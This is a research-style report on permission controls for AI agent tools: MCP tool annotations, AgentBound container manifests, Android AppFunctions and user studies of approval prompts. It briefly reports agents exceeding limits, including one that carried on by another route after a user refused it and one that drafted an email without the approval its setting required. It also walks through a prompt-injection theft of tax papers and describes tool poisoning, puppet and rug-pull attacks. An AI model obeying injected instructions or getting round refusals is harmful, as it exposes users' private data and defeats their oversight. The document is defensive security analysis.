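On an older Android phone, a backup app can't open the user's tax papers unless its manifest declares the storage permission. A tool annotation in the Model Context Protocol doesn't restrict access in this way. If the developer of a backup tool on a local MCP server changes `"readOnlyHint": false` to `true`, the agent application still sends the server the same `tools/call` message. The server can still upload the tax folder, or delete it, because the operating system checks the user account's file permissions and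 not the annotation. The inaccurate hint can only affect whether the application asks the user first.

A server could ask for confirmation itself, but *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), a study of code in 1,000 repositories, estimates that about 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation step. The estimate rests partly on a close reading of 40 repositories, and it stayed between 87% and 91% when the researchers left out any one of them. If the application skips its own confirmation dialog for a destructive tool, the tool usually runs without the user's confirmation.

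A false hint will fail the way a false manifest does only if someone adds a check outside the server. The research system AgentBound adds such a check, using permission manifests for tool servers.

Hints compare best with privacy labels when an entry is missing. Users conclude that an app doesn't collect location if its developer leaves it out of the label, so the omission benefits the developer. A tool with a missing hint instead gets the protocol's default value, which is the less favourable one.

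Developers often leave annotations out. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 195 working servers drawn at random from the MCP Registry, a public list of tool servers. Of their 2,766 tools, 1,626 (58.8%) had no annotations. The share was 17.3 percentage points lower in a hand-picked sample, which included many of the example servers that tend to have annotations. Developers seem to decide once for a whole server, since 72 of the 194 servers with tools had annotations on every tool and the other 122 had none.

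An application that followed the defaults strictly would have to treat more than half of these tools as possibly destructive. If it asked the user about each one, the user would soon develop approval fatigue. Hungerford and colleagues report that applications vary in how strictly they follow the defaults, which is unsurprising given how many tools lack annotations. If an application ignores the defaults, a tool's developer can benefit from omitting a hint, just as an app's developer can benefit from leaving a line out of a privacy label.

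Updates are the weakest point of tool hints. When an extension update adds a permission that triggers a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts the permission. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server can change a tool's hint from destructive to read-only, and the application does not have to tell the user. Since July 2026, MCP has also required servers to state, in milliseconds, how long an application may reuse the list of tools before fetching it again. An application can therefore keep acting on an old hint for a while after the server has corrected it.

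When a tool server runs on its developer's computers, the developer can change what a tool does without changing the tool's annotations. Google banned remotely hosted code in Chrome extensions partly to prevent this kind of change after review, but all of a remote tool server's code is remotely hosted.

### Why tools might declare too little

Android apps and Chrome extensions often request too many permissions, partly because extra permissions give the software more power and have little downside for the developer. Annotations give a tool no extra power, but a tool that appears safer than it is can face fewer approval prompts. These incentives suggest that tool developers will tend to understate their tools' risks, though the evidence for this is indirect.

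Applications reward reassuring hints. According to Hungerford and colleagues, annotations are most commonly used to decide when to show a confirmation prompt. *Tool Annotations*, the sales software company Outreach's documentation for its own tools, describes read-only tools as "safe to auto-approve". Daniel Vaughan's *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI also uses hints in its approval decisions. Privacy labels reward omission in a similar way, and they were wrong mostly because they left data out.

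The comparison with labels is imperfect, because many label errors came from developers who didn't know what their SDKs collected. Similarly, the developer of a tool that passes requests to another company's service may not know everything that service changes. Such mistakes would also look like understatement, even though the developer wasn't trying to avoid a prompt.

Other evidence suggests that the incentive is weak. If developers cared much about avoiding prompts, more of them would mark their read-only tools as read-only, which is honest and takes one line. Yet 122 of the 194 servers had no hints. One reason may be that there are often no prompts to avoid. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications from GitHub and found that only 37.2% made tool calls wait for approval. In the rest, the model could call any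 enabled tool, whatever its hints. A collection from GitHub probably includes many small projects, though, so the share of users who see prompts could be quite different.

Some developers also err towards caution. Outreach marks all its tools as open-world because they reach its own servers. The schema would arguably allow a closed-world label for some of them, since a tool that reads one company's database doesn't deal with an open-ended set of outsiders. The choice is safe, but it means an application can't use the hint to tell Outreach's tools apart.

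Tool developers have a reason to exaggerate a tool's abilities in its name and description, because the model uses these to choose tools. If a server describes its tool as more powerful or versatile than it is, the model may choose it over others. *When MCP Servers Attack* describes this as a form of attack, although an honest developer who wants more users has the same motive. A developer can also understate how dangerous the same tool is.

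The count of the 2,766 tools covers only whether hints were present. Better evidence would come from running many tools and checking their behavior against their hints, as researchers have checked app traffic against privacy labels.

### Tools that share a session

Even if every hint were true, an application could not judge a tool's risk from its hints alone, because the risk depends on which other tools the agent can use. In June 2025 Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, used the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Language models follow instructions they find in content and cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from an attacker's.

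Suppose a user connects three servers, one with a tool that searches email, one with a tool that reads files and one with a tool that fetches web pages. All three tools are honestly marked read-only. The theft could then go like this:

1. An attacker sends the user an email containing an instruction to look up the user's tax papers and open a web address that ends with the figures in them.
2. The user asks the agent to summarise new mail, and the model reads the instruction.
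3. If the model obeys, it calls the file tool and gets the tax papers.
4. It then calls the web tool with the attacker's address. The tool only fetches a page, but the request delivers the figures to the attacker's server.

An application that automatically approves read-only tools would never ask the user before running them. The web tool's open-world hint could help, and Hungerford and colleagues suggest a rule that blocks open-world tools once a session has accessed private data. But none of the four hints identifies tools that read private data, so the application would have to get that information elsewhere.

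Researchers have demonstrated a similar attack that combined a malicious description in a Google Calendar event, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer. The code tool was the most dangerous part, and the attack would have worked just as well if that tool had been built into the application. Hungerford and colleagues argue that MCP contributes by making such combinations easy to assemble, since users routinely connect several servers in one session.

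Someone other than a tool's developer could supply the missing information. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) used a language model to classify the tools on 1,360 servers by capability. For example, the model classified a tool that reads files as having access to private data, and a search tool as bringing in outside content. The automated analysis took about 11 minutes per server, which would be practical for a large directory or company.

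A malicious server can also interfere with a trusted one. MCP's design keeps servers from looking into each other, but the model reads the tool descriptions and results from all of them. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a malicious server can hide instructions in a tool's description that change how the agent uses another server's tools, for example by making it add a hidden recipient to the user's emails. The malicious tool doesn't have to run for this to work, because the model reads its description beforehand. *Trivial Trojans* (2025) describes a weather server that cannot query the user's banking server but can instruct the assistant to do so.

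Android's per-app permission lists had a milder form of this problem. If one app could read the contacts, another could use the network, and the two could exchange messages, then together they could upload the contacts, but neither app's installation page would have shown this. The lists did show dangerous combinations within a single app, since contacts and internet access appeared on the same page.

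On Android, however, the app with the contacts passed them on only if its developer was in on the scheme or had carelessly left a component open to other apps. An agent's model carries data between mail, file and web tools even if all their developers are honest and careful, because that is what the user installed it to do.

### What review by directories adds

Users find tool servers through directories, much as they find apps in a store, but a listing does not necessarily mean that anyone has reviewed the server. *Trivial Trojans* reported in 2025 that servers were spreading through GitHub and community directories without security vetting. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) flagged 377 servers in one directory, mcp.so, as vulnerable, and a manual check of 41 of them confirmed 37. It also found six suspicious tool descriptions there, four of which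 were demonstrations of attacks. Deliberate malice therefore seems to have been rare among the descriptions, although the search would have missed a tool whose only false claims were in its hints.

A directory that did review its servers could make hints reliable enough for applications to use. Stacklok's *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems* argues this for registries that compare each hint with the server's source code. A reviewer could confirm that a tool marked read-only writes no data to outside systems, or that a closed-world tool makes no network calls outside its domain. An application could then trust the server based on the directory's approval, which would meet the specification's condition for relying on hints. Stacklok sells software for managing MCP servers, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound within its limited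 scope.

Checking the hints is difficult. *When Neither Side Confirms* reports that people who closely read 40 repositories identified 319 destructive tools, of which the study's program had flagged only 54. The program missed 131 entirely, often because developers had registered them through other software or generated them from tables, and found the other 134 without recognising them as destructive. A program built to check hints might do better, but a directory that relied on one this weak would confirm many false read-only hints.

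Reviewers also need to see the code that users will run. *Exposed by Design* (2026) warns that servers in use may differ substantially from their registry entries. If a server runs on the user's own computer, a directory could approve one exact version and the application could refuse any other. If the server is remote, the user cannot confirm that it is running the reviewed code.

Finally, a reviewer who examines one server at a time cannot know which other servers a user will connect. In the example of the stolen tax papers, all three tools had accurate hints, and a careful directory reviewer would have approved each one.

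## Permission manifests enforced on agent tools, 2025 and 2026

A directory can approve a tool server before anyone installs it, but the server then runs with whatever rights its computer gives it. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a check on the running server. The server's developer writes a manifest modelled on Android's, and a separate program stops the server from using anything that the manifest and the user haven't allowed.

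### Cutting down Android's list

AgentBound's manifest can request 18 permissions, which the paper calls capabilities.

| Group | Permissions |
|---|---|
| Files | Read, write, delete |
| System | Read environment variables, set them, run commands, control other processes |
| Network | Connect to other computers, accept connections, use Bluetooth |
| Devices | Camera, microphone, speaker, screen capture |
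| Other | Location, notifications, read the clipboard, write to it |

The evaluation counts only 17. The researchers note that some programs may treat writing and deleting files as one permission, which might explain the difference.

Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues have published two accounts of how they chose their list of permissions. In *Securing AI Agent Execution* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, they started from Android's permissions and discarded those that seemed irrelevant to agents, such as access to contacts and text messages. They checked the rest against the system macOS uses to protect sensitive resources, then added some distinctions of their own, such as separate permissions for reading and writing the clipboard.

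The 2026 version starts from 11 papers about AI agents. The researchers extracted 16 uses from them, such as health care and personal assistance, and matched each use to the closest Android permissions. They compared the result with macOS, dropped permissions tied to phone hardware, such as body sensors, and merged precise and approximate location. Finally, they added environment variables, processes and the clipboard, because a system that blocks everything by default needs a way to allow them. Both accounts end with the same 18 entries, so the researchers probably used the survey of papers more to justify the list than to produce it.

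Many of Android's permissions name a kind of personal information, such as the contacts or the call log. Nearly all of AgentBound's permissions name a part of the computer. This makes sense on a desktop, where a person's contacts could be in a file or on a website, but it means the list has no permission for reading mail, and a mail tool needs only a network connection and a password.

### From the manifest to a container

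The manifest for the backup tool would contain these lines:

```json
"description": "Uploads a folder to the user's backup service.",
"capabilities": [
  "mcp.ac.filesystem.read",
  "mcp.ac.network.client"
]
```

They are as general as an Android manifest, and AgentBound narrows them each time the server starts:

1. The agent application reads the manifest and asks the user to approve particular resources. The user allows read-only access to `Documents/Taxes` and connections to `backup.example`.
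2. AgentBound starts the server in a container, an isolated environment that a program called Docker creates on the user's computer. It mounts the tax folder there as read-only, so the server cannot open any other folder of the user's or change the files in this one.
3. It looks up the IP address of `backup.example`, adds a firewall rule that allows connections to it, and blocks all other traffic.
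4. It gives the server only the environment variables that the user has approved. In this case there are none.

If the application asks for something the manifest doesn't cover, such as an environment variable, AgentBound stops the launch. The user's consent can therefore only narrow what the manifest allows, as on Android since 2015. That consent is much narrower than Android's because it covers one folder and one address. Under AgentBound, the backup server can send the tax papers only to `backup.example`, although a dishonest developer could still upload them to the wrong account there.

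Developers can put a fixed address in the manifest, which the agent's developer can then import. If the folder differs between runs, the user must consent each time.

The container has some gaps. AgentBound downloads the server's package before it closes the firewall, so any code that runs during installation has unrestricted network access. Firewall rules for IP addresses are imprecise because hosting companies often put many websites behind the same address. The published version controls only files, environment variables and the network. On some systems, a container could be given the camera or microphone, but only with full access or none. The researchers think that fine control of the clipboard, location and notifications would need a separate trusted program.

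The manifests that tool servers already come with have a different purpose. In its 2025 form, a server's entry in the MCP Registry (`server.json`) identifies the package to download or the remote address to contact, and lists the environment variables the user has to set. It doesn't list the folders the server will read or the websites it will contact. The manifest of a server packaged for Claude Desktop can ask the user to choose a folder, but the application only passes the choice to the server as a setting, which a dishonest server can ignore. Bühler and colleagues hope that developers will eventually include AgentBound's manifest in their packages.

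### What 296 servers would request

The researchers were able to download 296 of the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars in PulseMCP, a directory of about 6,000. For each server, a language model read the code and documentation and wrote five draft manifests, which a second model merged into one.

| Permission | Share of the 296 servers |
|---|---|
| Connect to other computers | 83.1% |
| Read environment variables | 79.6% |
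| Read files | 74.1% |
| Write files | 49.3% |
| Accept connections | 30.6% |

A model inferred these figures from the servers' code, and nobody checked them by running the servers. If they are roughly right, at least 57% of the servers need both to read files and to connect to other computers, because the two shares add up to 157%. A program needs both abilities to steal documents. A warning that listed these general permissions would appear on most servers and do as little to separate good ones from bad ones as Android's installation page did. AgentBound's protection comes mainly from the second step, in which the user names a folder and an address.

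To test whether their list was complete, the researchers also had the model write manifests using Android's full set of permissions. Internet access was again the most common permission, at 90.5%. A few servers appeared to need phone permissions, such as reading text messages, but they were using a debugging program to control a phone plugged into the computer. AgentBound's list covers this under the permission to run commands, which gives very little indication of what a server will do with the phone.

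The first set of manifests couldn't have shown that a permission was missing from the list, because the software rejected any draft that used an unlisted permission. The Android comparison is better evidence of whether the list is complete, though the two lists are closely related.

### Seventeen approvals from 96 requests

The generated manifests were 80.9% accurate, according to the paper's abstract. To measure this, the researchers posted the manifests of the 96 most popular servers on GitHub and asked each server's developers whether the permissions were correct and complete.

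| Reply | Servers |
|---|---|
| None | 71 |
| Accepted the manifest | 17 |
| Rejected it as inaccurate | 4 |
| Still discussing it | 4 |

The 80.9% is 17 out of 21 verdicts. With so few answers, the uncertainty range is about 60% to 92%, even if the developers who replied were typical of all 96. Some approvals were very short ("It's accurate, thanks") and don't show how carefully the developer had checked. Because none of these developers named a missing permission, the paper claims that the manifests missed nothing.

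In a second, more thorough check, two of the researchers read the code of 48 servers, 24 each, and wrote manifests by hand, which took about 20 minutes per server. The generated manifests agreed with the handwritten ones in 787 of 816 comparisons (17 permissions per server), or 96.4%, which the paper also gives as 96.5%.

That percentage makes the generator look more accurate than it is, because most servers need only a few of the 17 permissions. On average, a server needs about three of the five most common ones, so an empty manifest would match the researchers' choices on roughly four out of five permissions. Exact matches are a better measure. Of the 48 manifests, 28 (58%) were identical to the handwritten ones, 14 differed in one permission, and six differed in two or more.

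The paper reports that 23 of the 29 disagreements were permissions missing from the generated manifest. In an enforced system, a server with a missing permission stops working, so a developer would notice the mistake quickly. The direction of the errors is in some doubt, however, because the paper also gives a precision of 0.94 (the share of requested permissions that were needed) and a recall of 0.96 (the share of needed permissions that were requested). These scores would fit better if unnecessary permissions had been more common than missing ones.

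### Blanket access to environment variables

Developers who criticized their manifests mostly complained that they requested too much access. One objected to the permission to read environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to each program it starts. These often include secret keys for online services. The developer wanted the manifest to name the exact variables the server used, since a general permission also covers unrelated keys.

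Bühler and colleagues agreed, and said AgentBound would ask the user about the specific variables when the server starts. This limits what the server receives but weakens another protection. AgentBound stops an application that asks for more than the manifest allows, but a manifest with general access to environment variables allows a request for any of them. Almost 80% of the servers request this permission, so the user's answer is often the only safeguard.

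Another developer pointed out that the generated manifest requested file access for a server that used only online services. Stowaway found the same kind of mistake in Android apps, but here a language model made it after being told to list the fewest permissions possible. The researchers noticed that merging the drafts tended to remove unnecessary permissions, so the final manifests were better than a single attempt would have been. Some developers also suggested separating required permissions from optional ones, as Chrome does for extensions.

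Android developers had an incentive to request more permissions than their apps needed, and AgentBound leaves that incentive in place for tool developers. Bühler and colleagues cite a survey of 2,562 tool servers, which had no manifests, and it found that the servers often hold more privileges than they need.

### Which attacks the container stopped

The researchers first wrote a server that tried to steal a private login key. It succeeded without AgentBound. When they blocked only its network access, the server could read the key but not send it anywhere, and when they also restricted its file access, it couldn't read the key.

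They then ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections.

| Kind of attack | Servers | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection: hostile instructions reach the agent | 3 | 1 |
| Tool poisoning: instructions hidden in a tool's description | 2 | 2 |
| Puppet attack: one server's description changes how the agent uses another server's tool | 1 | 0 |
| Rug pull: a server changes its description after gaining the user's trust | 1 | 1 |
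| Application-level attack: hostile or faulty code in the server itself | 6 | 4 |
| Several kinds combined | 1 | In part |

AgentBound did not stop attacks that needed only the permissions the user had granted. In the puppet attack, for example, the agent changed the details of a call that another server was allowed to make. One application-level attack exploited a flaw in how a server queried a database it needed to do its job.

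Bühler and colleagues report that AgentBound prevented every attack that targeted system resources and exceeded the granted permissions. That is nearly true by definition. The tests do show that the container works as designed when its permissions are right, but the researchers wrote or checked the manifests themselves, and the tester who gave consent knew about the experiment. An ordinary user might have approved more permissions.

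AgentBound can also block some thefts that combine several honest tools, which no hint on a single tool can prevent. In the example of the stolen tax papers, the firewall would have blocked the connection to the attacker's address if the user had limited the web tool's server to a few approved websites. This limit is practical for an agent that reads one documentation site, but not for one that searches the whole web.

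AgentBound adds little delay. Starting a server in the container took about 90 to 430 milliseconds longer, not counting the time to download the package. After that, AgentBound added an average of 0.6 milliseconds per operation on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds on a Linux machine. An agent spends far longer than this waiting for its language model.

### Two mail tools at one address

Suppose a mail server offers one tool that searches the user's mail and another that deletes messages. The user wants the agent to find old invoices and never to delete anything. Both tools work by sending requests to the mail service:

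```
search_mail    GET     https://api.mail.example/messages?q=invoice
delete_mail    DELETE  https://api.mail.example/messages/1842
```

AgentBound controls network access by address, so it can't allow a tool that searches mail while blocking one that deletes it if both use the same service. When a manifest requests network access and the user approves `api.mail.example`, AgentBound finds the service's IP address and opens the firewall for it. Search and deletion requests both go to that address, and they differ only in their encrypted contents, which the firewall can't read.

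A gateway between the agent application and the server could do somewhat better. It receives the tool's name in each call, so it could reject every call to `delete_mail`. But it can't check that the server does only what the name suggests, so a dishonest server could delete messages while handling a permitted call to `search_mail`.

Only the mail service can reliably distinguish searching mail from deleting it. When a user connects a program to an online service, the service issues an access token, a secret that the program sends with every request. The service can attach access scopes to the token, which are named rights that it checks each time. If the token carries only a scope for reading mail, the service allows the search and refuses the deletion, regardless of the program's code.

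| Check | What it can tell apart | Search | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall around the server | Addresses | Allowed | Allowed |
| Gateway in front of the server | Names of tools | Allowed | Blocked if the server is honest |
| Mail service, with a read-only token | Operations on the mailbox | Allowed | Refused |

A local mail server would probably receive its token through an environment variable, so an AgentBound user would approve access to a variable named something like `MAIL_TOKEN`. The most important permission is the token's scope, which appears in neither the manifest nor the consent dialog. The user can't tell from the variable's name whether the token allows reading, deleting or sending mail.

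Scopes also belong to the token, not the tool. If the user later wants the agent to delete mail after asking for confirmation, the server needs a token that allows deletion, and its search tool can then use that token too. Running two copies of the server, each with its own token, would separate the permissions, but few people are likely to go to that trouble.

Sending mail causes the same difficulty, because a server confined to the mail service's address can still email private information to anyone. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for application-level filters as well as network ones, such as a list of the accounts that an agent may contact. In its tests of four open-source agents, an attacker could get all four to send unauthorised messages. One of them, NemoClaw, had a network filter that stopped it from fetching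 arbitrary web pages, but its message channel was an approved connection.

### Servers on someone else's computer

AgentBound runs the server in a container on the user's computer. The user can't do this if the server runs on its developer's machines. In that case, the user's firewall can block the agent application from contacting the server, but it can't control which files the server opens or where it sends the data it receives.

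Two limits remain. The agent application can withhold information from a remote server, which gets only what the application sends it and what it can fetch with its tokens. The services behind the server can also restrict those tokens. For a remote server that handles mail, the scope the user grants at the mail service is the closest equivalent to an enforced manifest entry, and it still applies if the developer later changes the server's code.

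Scopes have the same weaknesses as permission lists. A developer can request full mailbox access for a tool that only searches, and the user decides once, on a page that may list rights in unfamiliar terms. The theft at Cyberhaven began on such a page. A read-only scope also doesn't control what happens to the mail after the remote server reads it.

### The agent as an operating system

Pirch and colleagues argue that agents should copy more from operating systems than their permission lists. In their comparison, the language model is an untrusted user who could be tricked at any time. Tools correspond to system calls, which programs use to request actions from the kernel. The software that runs the agent corresponds to the kernel and must enforce its rules even when the model has been deceived. Telling the model to be careful with private files doesn't count as protection, because a later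 instruction can override it.

Skills are packages of instructions, sometimes including programs, that extend what an agent can do. Under one proposal, skills would declare permissions as mobile apps do, and the agent's software would enforce those permissions on every tool call. A weather skill, for example, would have no access to private mail. The proposal predicts that users will tire of approving permission requests and grant too much, as phone users have.

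None of the four agents they tested came close to this. They ran 16 attacks against each agent, mostly using its developers' recommended default settings. All 16 succeeded against OpenClaw, the most popular agent, and seven succeeded against IronClaw, which its developers designed for security. IronClaw has four permissions and runs tools in a sandbox, but the sandbox covers only tools that IronClaw calls directly, not those from MCP servers. A gap like that can defeat the other protections, because an attacker can deliver a malicious tool through it.

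The comparison is weakest on memory. A kernel keeps each program from reading the others' memory, but all four agents put every tool's results into a single context, the text the model reads before choosing its next step. A hostile web page can therefore influence what the model does with a private file. Pirch and colleagues believe an agent could give each tool call its own small context with only the data it needs, but they found no agent that did so. AgentBound separates the servers from each other but does not change this shared context.

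### Tools declared to Android

Android could enforce permissions on agent tools with the system it already had for apps. Google has added AppFunctions, which let an app offer some of its functions to agents on the same phone. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* describes them as the mobile equivalent of MCP tools, and one of Google's examples is a function that searches a user's email. AppFunctions require Android 16 or later.

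The developer lists each function in an XML file, to which the app's manifest refers. A shortened entry for the mail search looks like this:

```xml
<appfunction>
  <id>searchEmails</id>
  <enabledByDefault>true</enabledByDefault>
</appfunction>
```

Android keeps an index of these functions that agents can search. To call a function in another app, an agent needs the `EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS` permission. According to a copy of Android's source code published by the e Foundation, the agent must also be on the device's allowlist, and the user can approve or refuse its access. utzcoz (2026), who blogs about Android's internals, writes that the system server contacts the app only after checking the agent, its permissions and access grants, any company policy, and whether the function is enabled. As with Android's older permissions, the check happens outside both the app and the agent.

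Android receives the function's name with every call, so it can treat searching and deleting as separate requests, which the firewall in the mail example couldn't. If the mail app offers `searchEmails` but no delete function, an agent can't delete mail through AppFunctions. The app's description of a function could be false, just as a tool server's could, but the developer would gain little from this because the app already has the user's mail and Android limits what else it can reach. A local MCP server with false descriptions can often reach all the user's files.

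AppFunctions mainly restricts the agent. Google's *android.app.appfunctions* describes agents as "trusted, system-privileged applications", a much smaller group than the programs that can connect to an MCP server. Newer versions of Android no longer identify the calling agent to the app, so the app's developer can't accept one agent and reject another. Google, the phone's manufacturer and the user make that decision.

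User control over agents' access to apps on Android is still developing. According to Google's *AppFunctionManager*, version 37.2 of Android's programming interface lets developers declare that their app supports user control while the app is running. If they don't, Android gives the agent "always allow" access at installation, although the user can restrict it later in the settings. Google says that a future version will ignore this declaration, which presumably means that all apps will have to use the new system. Android 6.0 made the same change for ordinary permissions, and developers could delay it then too. Android Authority has found a settings page in a test version of Android 17 that is meant to list the agents with access to apps.

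There is little experience to judge any of this by. The Android Developers Blog reported in February 2026 that Gemini, Google's assistant, could already use AppFunctions for calendars, notes and tasks on some phones, but the connection between the two was still in private preview in May.

Android also checks each call separately. Google gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a recipe in an email and add the ingredients to a shopping list. The agent reads the email through one app and passes the ingredients to another, and Android approves both calls because the agent has access to both apps. If the email contained a hostile instruction, the agent could use the same two calls to pass private data from one app to the other.

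*Mobile-MCP* (Li, He and colleagues, March 2026) proposes opening the system to any assistant. An app declares a service in its manifest, with a description and a list of the functions it offers, and an assistant finds it by asking Android which installed apps have such a service. The assistant then calls the functions through intents, the messages that Android apps have always exchanged, and Android checks the caller's privileges. The researchers tested this with one app, which recorded working hours and had three functions.

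However, Android checks permission only for a service as a whole. Mobile-MCP puts the function's name inside the message, so a mail app that offered searching and deleting through one service would have the same problem as the firewall. The developer could put deletion in a second service with its own permission. Li and colleagues leave open whether Android's existing permissions are enough to control AI assistants.

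Agents may not stay limited to the functions that apps declare. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* describes two other routes. One is a remote MCP server run by the app's developer, where the phone's checks on functions don't apply. The other is Computer Control, which has not yet been released. It will let an assistant installed by the manufacturer operate an app through its screen, without any change to the app. Such an assistant could delete mail by pressing the mail app's delete button, even if the developer hadn't declared a function for it.

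## Asking people to approve what agents do, 2025 and 2026

AgentBound asks the user to name a folder and an address, a mail service asks which rights a token should have, and some agent applications ask for approval before they call a tool. These protections all depend on the user's answer. Phone users often misunderstood such questions, and researchers have begun to test whether people do better with agents.

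### Two assumptions that agents break

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, argue that neither install-time permission lists nor runtime prompts, the two systems phones use, suit agents. An install-time list works only if the developer knows in advance what the software will need, but an agent works this out as it goes, from the user's request and the results its tools return. Runtime prompts work only if there are few of them. An agent booking a flight may need the traveller's name, date of birth, travel dates and card details, and a user who had to approve each one would save little effort by using the agent.

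Phone apps, like agents, use protected data constantly, but Android prompts rarely because one answer covers all later uses of a permission and the list of permissions is short and fixed. An agent application could remember answers too, but its list of permissions would have no obvious limit. Wu and colleagues needed 142 kinds of data for only 65 sample requests and 21 tools. The right answer also depends on which tool receives the data, since an airline may need a passport number that a music service doesn't.

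Wu and colleagues accept that install-time permissions could still suit one step, in which the user connects an agent to an online account.

### What people let an assistant share

The researchers recruited 205 people in the United States and asked them to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could pass data to a tool. The choices were to always share the data, share it this time, refuse this time or never share it. In five questions, the researchers added data that the tool didn't need. They also asked about privacy attitudes at the start and warned in every question that the assistant might collect too much. Participants therefore had more reason to be careful than they would have in ordinary use.

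97% of participants shared unneeded data at least once. Nobody made the appropriate choice every time, and fewer than one in five made it for at least 90% of the data. People were more careful with sensitive information, and even withheld their social security number in 46% of cases where the tool needed it.

Participants also said which data they thought each task required. They shared unnecessary data 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was required, and 38% of the time when they recognized it wasn't. Better explanations could reduce the first kind of mistake but would do little about the second. However, the participants had nothing at stake and the researchers decided what each tool needed, so some of this sharing may reflect indifference to an imaginary assistant.

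### Predicting the answers

Wu and colleagues propose that software learn a user's preferences and answer most requests itself. Their system gives a language model the user's earlier decisions and details such as age group and attitude to privacy. It adds predictions from collaborative filtering, a method common in recommendation systems, based on the decisions of people who gave similar answers.

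| Method | Requests answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share everything | All | 69.3% |
| Prediction without the user's earlier decisions | All | 66.9% |
| Prediction with decisions from 1 to 4 earlier requests | All | 77.7% |
| Prediction with the full history | All | 85.1% |
| Full history, only when the system is confident | 25.9% | 94.4% |

The first row follows from the study's data, in which 5,244 of 7,563 decisions were to share. For a new user, the system therefore does slightly worse than a rule that shares everything. With the full history it does much better, but it would still share about 15% of the data that people had said never to share. An earlier program for predicting Android permissions also recognised grants more easily than refusals.

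The test also left out every answer that included "ask me next time", which made up more than half of the answers about data that the tools needed. The 85.1% therefore applies only to decisions where people had already made up their minds. If the system acts only when it is confident, the user still has to answer about three quarters of the requests.

The errors were worst for some of the most sensitive data. The system was right about payment details only 59% of the time, mostly because it refused to share details that users would have shared. Refusing is safer than oversharing, but it would leave the agent unable to pay for the flight.

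### Prompts in current products

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that missing or uninformed review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't explain what the action would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Incident reports leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

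Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described reading familiar prompts less carefully over time and sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry. These are first-hand accounts of habituation, which the phone dialog studies could only infer. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on with another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit. When a phone user denies an app access to the contacts, the phone blocks every attempt the app makes to read them, but refusing an agent's request may block only one call, and the agent may have another tool that reaches the same file.

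Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions. They looked for three qualities:

- **Low effort.** The user can write rules in ordinary language, or the system predicts them. Twelve systems had this.
- **Formal policies.** The rules have a precise form that a program can check. Eleven had this.
- **Deterministic enforcement.** Ordinary code or the user decides each case, instead of a language model whose judgement may vary. Twelve had this.

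Michael and Roesner conclude that no system fully combines all three. But their lists include a system called FORGE under each heading, and they don't explain what it lacks, so the combination is rare, if it exists at all. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, which phones have long allowed.

In May and June 2026, they also tried five commercial products, giving each agent small tasks under different settings.

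| Product | Who approved actions | What the user could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | The user, but sometimes a model | Turn off the model's approvals without blocking the tool |
| Claude Cowork | The user | Withdraw a session's access to a folder |
| Codex | The user, or a model if the user chose this | Choose model approval for some tools only |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | The user | Approve actions in advance |
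| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nobody, for actions in its remote browser | Set any permissions for that browser |

The products mostly either prompted users often or let a model decide, and users couldn't easily inspect the model's decisions. Claude did both under one label, "Needs approval". With that setting, it created an email draft without asking, and its log marked the call as needing no approval. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. An unsent draft does little harm, but a user who chose that setting would reasonably expect to be asked. Companies change these products often, so the details may already be out of date.

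### Rules written in advance

A user could avoid both extremes by writing a few lasting rules. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The user's instructions required 11 of these actions, and the other seven went beyond the instructions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

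One group approved every action. A second group saw only the actions that a model had not approved. Before the day began, the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
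| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the difference from the first group remained statistically reliable, but the difference from the second did not. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

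Some people in this group had chosen "never" and so didn't see certain prompts, which would leave the more permissive people answering. That can't be the whole explanation, because its members approved an average of 3.8 of the seven unrequested actions, compared with 2.8 among those who approved everything individually. Yan couldn't establish the cause.

Calling an action "overreach" because nobody requested it is also debatable. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and many travellers would be glad of it. The pattern is the same without that action, with approval rates of 32%, 40% and 61% for the other six. The result also held among the 94 participants who were randomly assigned to groups before Yan added more people to the group that wrote rules.

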